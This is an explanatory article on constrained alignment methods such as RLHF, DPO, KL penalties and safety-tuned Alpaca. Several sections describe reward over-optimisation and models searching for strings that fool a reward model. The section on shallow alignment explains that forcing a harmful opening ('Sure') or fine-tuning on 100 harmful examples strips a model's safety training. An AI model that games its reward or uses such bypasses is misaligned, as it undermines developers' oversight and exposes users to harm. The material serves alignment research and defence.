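# Constrained alignment methods for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

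## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the instruction-tuned starting model

Constrained alignment methods aim to make a language model more helpful while limiting how much harm its answers do and how far its behaviour moves from that of the starting model. They are part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The methods start from a model that already follows instructions, and most adjust it using human judgments about which of two answers is better. Much of the published evidence comes from one small model from 2023, so that model's age and behaviour matter for almost every result.

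### What instruction tuning produces

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions. Instruction tuning narrows this gap by training the model further to reproduce good answers to a collection of instructions. For this step, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with answers from hired labellers.

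A language model can write the answers used for instruction tuning. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* by tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 demonstrations. They generated these for less than $500 by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more examples in the style of 175 instructions with human-written answers. Tuning took three hours on eight processors. The five student authors compared the two models' answers blind and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The team warned in its announcement that it had not designed adequate safety measures, and it later took down its public demo, partly because the content filters were inadequate.

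An instruction-tuned starting model answers harmful requests as well as harmless ones because its demonstrations pair instructions with compliant answers, and few show a refusal. Training therefore does little to make it treat a request for burglary advice differently from a request for a recipe. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that several popular instruction-tuned models complied with plainly malicious instructions. They then tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. A few hundred safety examples made the model substantially safer, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. Larger numbers made it refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds, a fault known as over-refusal. The number of safety examples is therefore a rather blunt control, because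 it does not specify how much harm should remain, whereas a harm constraint is meant to specify this.

### Where the two goals conflict

The standard example of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024), a Peking University paper on which much of the later work builds. A user asks for help figuring out how to be a serial killer. One answer refuses to advise on illegal activities. The other says that the job requires careful planning and patience, then starts to explain the steps. The second answer better addresses the request, but the refusal is less harmful. In their slides, Dai and colleagues label the two answers "Safe but Helpless" and "Unsafe but Helpful".

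Part of this conflict comes from how helpfulness is defined. The *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose annotation method Dai and colleagues adopted, defines helpfulness by an answer's quality, clarity and relevance, without considering harm. Under this definition, accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful. Asking annotators for a single overall preference would remove the conflict from the labels, but it would also remove the separate measure of harm needed to set a limit. Annotators also seem to find the single question harder. Dai and colleagues measured 69.00% agreement on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they asked about each separately, compared with 61.65% for one overall preference.

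Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to predict which of two answers people would choose. A model trained mainly on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture learned to predict both, and larger models handled the mixture better.

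It is less clear how often the two goals conflict outside such examples. Dai and colleagues write that they conflict in most scenarios, but a result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) seems at odds with this. A model trained only on the helpfulness reward, with no measure of harm, still won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons against its starting model, while Safe RLHF won 76.5%. Better answers are apparently often safer too, and sharp conflict may be largely limited to requests like the serial killer's. However, a win rate only compares two models, so the helpfulness-only model could still give many dangerous answers.

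### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Most of these methods start from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that an annotator preferred and an answer y⁻ that the annotator rejected. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. When annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately, the same two answers can form opposite pairs, as the serial-killer answers do.

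To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. Ranking answers doesn't require one, but a limit on harm needs a fixed point. The cost model in Safe RLHF, which scores harmfulness, is therefore also trained on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

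A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise

L(r) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where E is the average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one, and grows when it puts them in the wrong order.

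Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a teacher. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each single update small. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, the standard aim is to maximise

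E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts and π's answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The loss to minimise is this expression with its sign reversed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same aim without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result, that the model which maximises the RLHF objective has the form

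π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two language models and the preference pairs:

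L(π) = −E[ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))].

Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The model learns whichever order the labels give, so training on the helpfulness labels of the serial-killer pair moves it towards the murderous answer, while training on the safety labels moves it towards the refusal.

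### Two meanings of "constrained"

The word "constrained" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

One kind of constraint limits how far the model can move from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call the KL term in the RLHF objective a constraint, and explain that it keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. Strictly speaking, the term is a penalty, because it sets no maximum distance and a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it at any distance. In DPO, the penalty enters through the reference model in the loss rather than as a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

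"Constrained" can also mean that harm is limited. A cost model gives each answer a score c, higher for more harmful answers, and training must keep that cost at or below a threshold t, even if exceeding it would make the model more helpful. A method that is constrained only in the KL sense sets no such limit, so a model could stay very close to Alpaca while giving every harmful answer that Alpaca gives.

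Most methods use both, with departure as a penalty and harm as a constraint:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ t.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the problem in almost this form, but they require the model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a chosen margin. The two versions are mathematically equivalent because the reference model's average is a fixed number. The combination also appears in methods that never change the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same kind of objective and applies the result while a frozen model generates its answers. Safe RLHF somewhat mixes the two meanings, because Dai and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward and also add it to the cost.

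### The standard test bed

Huang and colleagues use an experimental set-up that recurs throughout the field. Their reference model is a version of Alpaca-7B that the Peking University group retrained. PaddleNLP's *alpaca-7b-reproduced*, a copy of the model card, lists different training software and a different conversation template from Stanford's original. The first commit in the group's own repository, PKU-Alignment's *alpaca-7b-reproduced* (2023), is dated 17 July 2023.

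Huang and colleagues use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers, and separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. *BeaverTails* describes how the group produces labels of this kind. Ji and colleagues took questions that earlier researchers had written to provoke harmful answers and had Alpaca-7B answer each one several times. Annotators marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to child abuse. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, always ranking safe answers as less harmful than unsafe ones.

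The scores come from two models that the group released under the name Beaver, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward for helpfulness and beaver-7b-v1.0-cost for harm. Both are based on LLaMA-7B. Huang and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for the true reward and true safety score.

Dai and colleagues said they started from Alpaca-7B because it was a competent chat assistant of a manageable size and because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, sometimes to the same prompt. Annotators judged 53.08% of its answers harmful on their evaluation prompts and 57.32% in the first BeaverTails release. These prompts lean heavily towards harmful requests, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. A near-even split supplies many pairs in which one answer is safe and the other is not. It also leaves plenty of room for improvement, which makes large gains easier to obtain than on a model that already refuses most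 harmful requests.

Dai and colleagues acknowledged that their base model predated Llama 2 and expected a newer one to do better. Later papers nevertheless still use parts of their setup. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses Alpaca-7B as its baseline, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10,000 entries from the Peking University data and later "unified" versions of the Beaver reward and cost models. The data has changed more than the models. The final version of BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, up from about 30,000 in the first release. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, by Ji, Hong and colleagues, has 265,000 pairs with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, and its answers come from several Llama-family models.

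The other common source is Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which Bai and colleagues collected in conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so those conversations became more harmful as they went on. Each comparison therefore records a judgement of either helpfulness or harmfulness, but not both. Researchers need another source to learn how helpful the replies to a harmful request were, or whether the less harmful reply was safe.

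## Staying close to the reference model: the KL divergence

The KL divergence, which the RLHF objective uses as a penalty, compares the probabilities that the trained model π and the reference model π₀ give to the same answers:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

where E is the average over prompts x and over answers y that π itself writes. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. At a distance of one nat, the trained model's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under π as under π₀. Identical models have a divergence of zero, and it is never negative. In practice, developers estimate it by drawing answers from the trained model, computing each answer's log probability under both models and averaging the difference.

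The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. KL(π ‖ π₀) rises sharply when the trained model π moves probability onto answers that the reference model π₀ almost never gave, but only slightly when π gives up an answer altogether. If the reference model refuses 30% of the time, a model that never refuses but otherwise keeps the same proportions has a divergence of only ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats. In the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence is infinite.

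### A penalty or a hard limit

The standard RLHF objective is the penalty form, in which β is the reward that must be gained to justify one nat of divergence from the reference model π₀. The limit form instead maximises E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K, where K is a fixed upper limit in nats.

The two forms have the same solutions. Suppose π* is the best model for some β, and call its divergence K. Any other model within K nats has a penalty no larger than that of π*. If it also had a higher reward, its penalised score would be higher, contradicting the choice of π*. So π* is also the best model within the limit K. Conversely, raising β from near zero moves the optimum smoothly from the highest-scoring answers back to the reference model, so each limit in between corresponds to some β. In constrained optimisation, β is called the Lagrange multiplier of the KL limit.

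In practice the two are less interchangeable. A developer who fixes β doesn't know in advance what divergence will result. The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the average divergence over all prompts, which corresponds to using the same β for every prompt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) limits the divergence for each prompt separately, so β generally differs between prompts.

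### The optimum, with a three-answer example

DPO relies on the known form of the best model, π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). To see why this is the optimum, solve it for the reward, as DPO does, and put the result into the penalised objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*, so the optimum is unique. This is known as exponential tilting because each answer's probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Yang and colleagues deduced that a model that respects the KL limit and falls short of the best possible reward by a small amount ε must lie within ε/β nats of π*, so no very different model does almost as well.

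For example, a harmful prompt might have three possible answers: A gives full harmful help, B refuses and C gives safe partial help. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.5 · e² = 3.69, B's is 0.3 and C's is 0.2 · e = 0.54. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 4.54, gives the probabilities in the last column.

| | Reward | Cost | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full harmful help | 2 | +3 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
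| B, refusal | 0 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| C, safe partial help | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Average reward | | | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| Average cost | | | 0.40 | 1.43 | 2.12 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

This calculation does not use the costs. Since the most helpful answer is also the most harmful, average cost rises from 0.40 to 2.12 as the model becomes more helpful. A larger β makes the rise smaller, but no value of β brings the cost below the reference model's 0.40, so going below that level requires a separate harm constraint.

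### How much reward a departure can buy

Experiments had suggested that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh proved that if rewards under the reference model have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the gain in reward cannot exceed √(2σ² · KL), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. In the example, every reward lies within one point of the midpoint, so σ can be set to 1. The upper bound at β = 1 is then √(2 · 0.235) = 0.69, and the actual gain is 0.55.

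Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the ceiling with an exact formula. The reward gained by the optimum is β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence in both directions added together:

E over π* [r] − E over π₀ [r] = β · (KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*)).

This follows from the tilting formula. Taking logarithms shows that KL(π* ‖ π₀) equals the optimum's average reward divided by β, minus ln Z, and that KL(π₀ ‖ π*) equals ln Z minus the reference model's average reward divided by β. The ln Z terms cancel when the two divergences are added. In the example with β = 1, ln Z is 1.513, so the divergences are 1.748 − 1.513 = 0.235 and 1.513 − 1.200 = 0.313. Their sum, 0.548, is the gain in average reward, 1.748 − 1.200.

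The gain equals the covariance between the reward and exp(r/β)/Z under the reference model alone. A developer can therefore estimate the best possible gain before any training by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this usually takes fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. It takes more when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

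They plotted the resulting limit for Zephyr-7B on BeaverTails safety prompts and for Pythia-1B on summarising Reddit posts. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt) stayed well below the limit at every divergence tested. Sampling many answers and keeping the best came close to the limit throughout.

### Best-of-n sampling

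Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. It changes no weights, but it does change the probability of each answer that reaches the user, so it has a KL divergence too. Researchers long used the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Mroueh showed that under fairly mild assumptions this is an upper bound, and that it is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two answers share a score.

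With n = 2 in the example, answer A is selected unless neither draw produces it, so its probability is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. C gets 0.16 and B gets 0.09. The true divergence is 0.160 nats, somewhat below the formula's 0.193. The average reward is 1.660, nearly the best possible at the same divergence, which is about 1.662.

Theory partly explains why the gap is so small. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and the tilted optimum converge as answers get longer, but they assumed that each token is independent of the others. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the proof to answers in which each token depends on those just before it, provided that the reward is a sum of local scores. They also found that, for a single draw, the two coincide exactly only when the rewards follow an exponential curve that tails off below a fixed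 maximum, which real rewards are unlikely to do exactly.

The drawback is the amount of computation required, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to approach the high end of their limit, which is practical for an experiment but hardly for a deployed assistant.

### Over-optimisation of the reward model

The main reason to stay close to the reference model is that the reward model is reliable only near the answers it was trained on. Optimising too hard for its scores eventually makes the answers worse even as the scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation and is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

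Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, and optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. As the divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

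- d(a − b · d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves fell away more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

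One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a confused description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, and the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and the gold reward is itself only another model's estimate.

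Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and beyond that, more data helped. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues' result raises doubts about methods that rely on the KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference model, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. However, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that combining a small KL penalty with several reward models prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance.

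These experiments used GPT-3-era models, but the pattern has also appeared elsewhere. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

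### Aiming for a reward target

A limit on KL controls over-optimisation indirectly, because the divergence at which quality peaks varies with the reward model and the training method. Moskovitz et al. (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrain the reward instead. They use several reward models, each of which measures a different aspect of quality and is a useful guide only up to a certain score. Their method tries to keep each score within its useful range.

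*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The method first trains a model with PPO and no KL penalty, then plots its gold score against its proxy score to find the proxy reward beyond which the gold score stops improving. A second training run then keeps the model as close as possible to π₀ while hitting that proxy reward.

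For one reward model, the solution is again an exponentially tilted π₀. In the three-answer example, minimizing the divergence while requiring an average reward of 1.53 gives the β = 2 column of the table. The method therefore reaches the same models as a KL limit, but the developer sets a reward target, which is easier to relate to the point where the reward model fails. The gain is larger with several reward models, because each target has its own Lagrange multiplier. Training adjusts these multipliers, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights by hand.

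Finding the targets is the weak point, since it takes trial runs and a trusted evaluation to see where quality peaks. Moskovitz et al. also proposed a variant that searches for the targets during a single run, but the search still needs a better measure of quality than the reward models.

### Bounds for imperfect rewards

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived that the loss in true reward at the optimum depends on the exponential of the reward model's error divided by β. If the reward model overrates one answer by one point, that answer's odds against a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of 1.6 at β = 2, 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Averaging several reward models shrinks independent errors in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but it doesn't reduce errors the models share, which are likely when all of them were trained from the same base model.

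A different question is how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled rewards as independent draws from a bell curve and proved that the true gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so a model can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those. The budget should therefore grow with ln(pM): a smaller one wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

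Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and M ran from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line in M. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. Returns diminish fast under either formula. Increasing the data 500-fold, from the smallest M tested to the largest, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. They used best-of-n and reweighted samples, so the rule has yet to be shown to hold when training changes a model's weights.

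### Heavy-tailed rewards

All these results become much weaker if extreme rewards are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some models reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is exp(−√t), which falls more slowly than an exponential. Shifting a share s of the answers to rewards above t adds at most s · √t nats of KL divergence but raises the average reward by about s · t. With t = 10,000 and s = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.1 nats and the gain is about 10 points. Raising t and shrinking s can make the gain arbitrarily large while keeping the divergence within 0.1 nats.

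Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proposed replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1)) · ln E over π₀ [(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))^α].

Raising the ratio to the power α penalises a large increase in the probability of a few answers much more heavily. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on the divergence then keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, they raised the proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty the gold reward rose and then collapsed, but under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it mostly levelled off.

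Part of this difference may reflect a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues used the same β throughout, and the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence.

It is also unclear how often the problem arises. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, which is why they had to create the heavy tails. But in a separate experiment, they trained a Qwen3-1.7B model to search for strings of tokens that fool an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Under the KL penalty, heavy tails appeared without any transformation, and the gold score again rose and then fell. Light tails on ordinary answers therefore give limited assurance when a model is trained to search for exceptions.

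### Rare prompts behind a small average

A common objection to the KL limit is that averaging over prompts can hide a large change on a rare one. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous and the reference model refuses it 99.9% of the time. If the trained model always complies, with the same distribution over compliant answers as the reference model, the KL divergence on that prompt is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats. This adds only 0.0007 nats to the average, too little to matter under any realistic budget. Gao and colleagues similarly noted that tiny, well-targeted changes could substantially alter behaviour within a small KL budget.

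One answer is to set the limit for each prompt, as Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do in their theory. But a single β already gives some protection, because at the optimum each nat of divergence carries the same penalty on every prompt, however rare the prompt is. For compliance to rise from 0.1% to even 50%, the reward model would have to score the compliant answers about 6.9β above the refusal. This can't happen with β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 2, as in the three-answer example.

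Both replies are sound for the exact optimum, but neither covers everything that training does. A reward model that scores only helpfulness may well rate a dangerous answer far above a refusal, and a small β makes that gap affect the policy more. Training also computes rewards and divergences only for the prompts it uses, but changing the weights affects answers to other prompts too. No KL penalty applies to a dangerous request that never appears in training, which is one reason to also measure how far the weights or hidden states move from those of the reference model.

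## Other measures of change: tokens, weights, hidden states and abilities

A small KL divergence limits how much a model's behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of answers of any given kind can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, refusals, burglary instructions or correct proofs can each become at most 10 percentage points more or less common. This bound holds only on average over the prompts measured, and only when the model writes the whole answer, including its opening words. Researchers therefore also examine which tokens changed, how the weights and hidden states moved, and how well the model still does on general tests.

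### Change by token position

A language model writes one token at a time, so the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each position:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ π₀(· | x, y_{<t}))],

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. The total doesn't show where the change lies. Suppose the reference model begins half of its answers to a harmful request with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", and safety training cuts "Sure" to 1% but changes nothing else. The divergence is 0.64 nats, all of it at the first token. Harmful answers almost disappear, but anyone who can make the answer start with "Sure" gets the reference model back unchanged.

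Real safety training comes fairly close to this, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions, all now several generations old. For each of 330 harmful instructions, they obtained a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then computed the divergence between the base and chat models' next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

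The first few tokens were also nearly sufficient for safety. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no safety training, to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, the chat model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

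These measurements use harmful answers that the chat model almost never writes, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over answers that the model does write. This difference helps explain the result, because once a model reliably refuses, its behavior after a harmful opening affects neither the reward nor the penalty, so RLHF provides no training signal to change it.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) made this argument precise for training that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty. It defined the harm information at position t as the average variance in expected harm caused by the choice of token t. The training signal at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information. When the weight on harm is small, the KL divergence at that position is at most proportional to the harm information. If the first k tokens determine whether an answer is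 harmful, later positions get no training signal. Better optimisation can't change this, because a shallow change is the best solution to that training objective.

DPO fits this account less well, because its loss includes every token of the rejected answer, so later positions receive some signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues, however, that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all concentrate the training signal on early tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a staged version, so how deep the suppression goes depends on the training procedure as well as the objective.

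The change can also occur later in the output. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation before it decides whether to answer. The divergence caused by training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, as Young's theory would predict.

### Deepening the change, or protecting the first tokens

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

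The other remedy addresses fine-tuning by customers, which can undo safety training very quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed a loss with a separate β for each position:

L(π) = −E[Σₜ (2/βₜ) · ln σ(βₜ · ln(π(yₜ | x, y_{<t}) / π_s(yₜ | x, y_{<t})))],

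where π_s is the safety-trained model from which fine-tuning starts. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token multiplied by a weight,

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ · gₜ),

where gₜ is how far the token's log probability has risen above its starting value. Every weight starts at 1. Once a token has gained one nat, its weight is 0.24 if βₜ = 2 but still 0.95 if βₜ = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that, so the opening tokens soon stop moving while the rest of the answer can adapt.

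With this loss, fine-tuning on the harmful examples left the rate of harmful answers at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. On harmless tasks, Llama did almost as well at summaries and database queries as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The defence works only if the company that hosts the model controls the loss, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one. It also requires a starting model that is already safe, which Alpaca is not.

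Young's analysis also suggests penalizing a model for failing to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. At positions where whether the response is harmful is already determined, the optimal model under this penalty raises the log-odds of a refusal token by a fixed amount. If the reference model would recover 1% of the time, raising the log-odds by 5 increases that to 60%.

### Restricting how the weights move

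Another group of methods lets safety training change the model freely except in directions that matter for general abilities. One is NSPO, which Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. For each weight matrix W, it works as follows.

1. Run the starting model on 1,000 general examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and collect the vectors that enter W as the columns of a matrix K. The layer's outputs on this text are WK.
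2. Compute KKᵀ, which is much smaller than K, and find its eigenvectors. Those with large eigenvalues are directions that general text uses heavily.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and put them in a matrix Û. General text hardly uses these directions.
4. During safety training, replace each gradient G with GÛÛᵀ, so that the update is W ← W − η · GÛÛᵀ, where η is the step size.

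Since ÛᵀK is almost zero, the updated matrix gives almost the same outputs on the general text as before. For example, suppose general inputs all point along (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4). The projection turns the gradient into (0, 4). A general input then produces the same output as before, while the output for a harmful prompt with input vector (0.6, 0.8) still changes by 3.2 times the step size.

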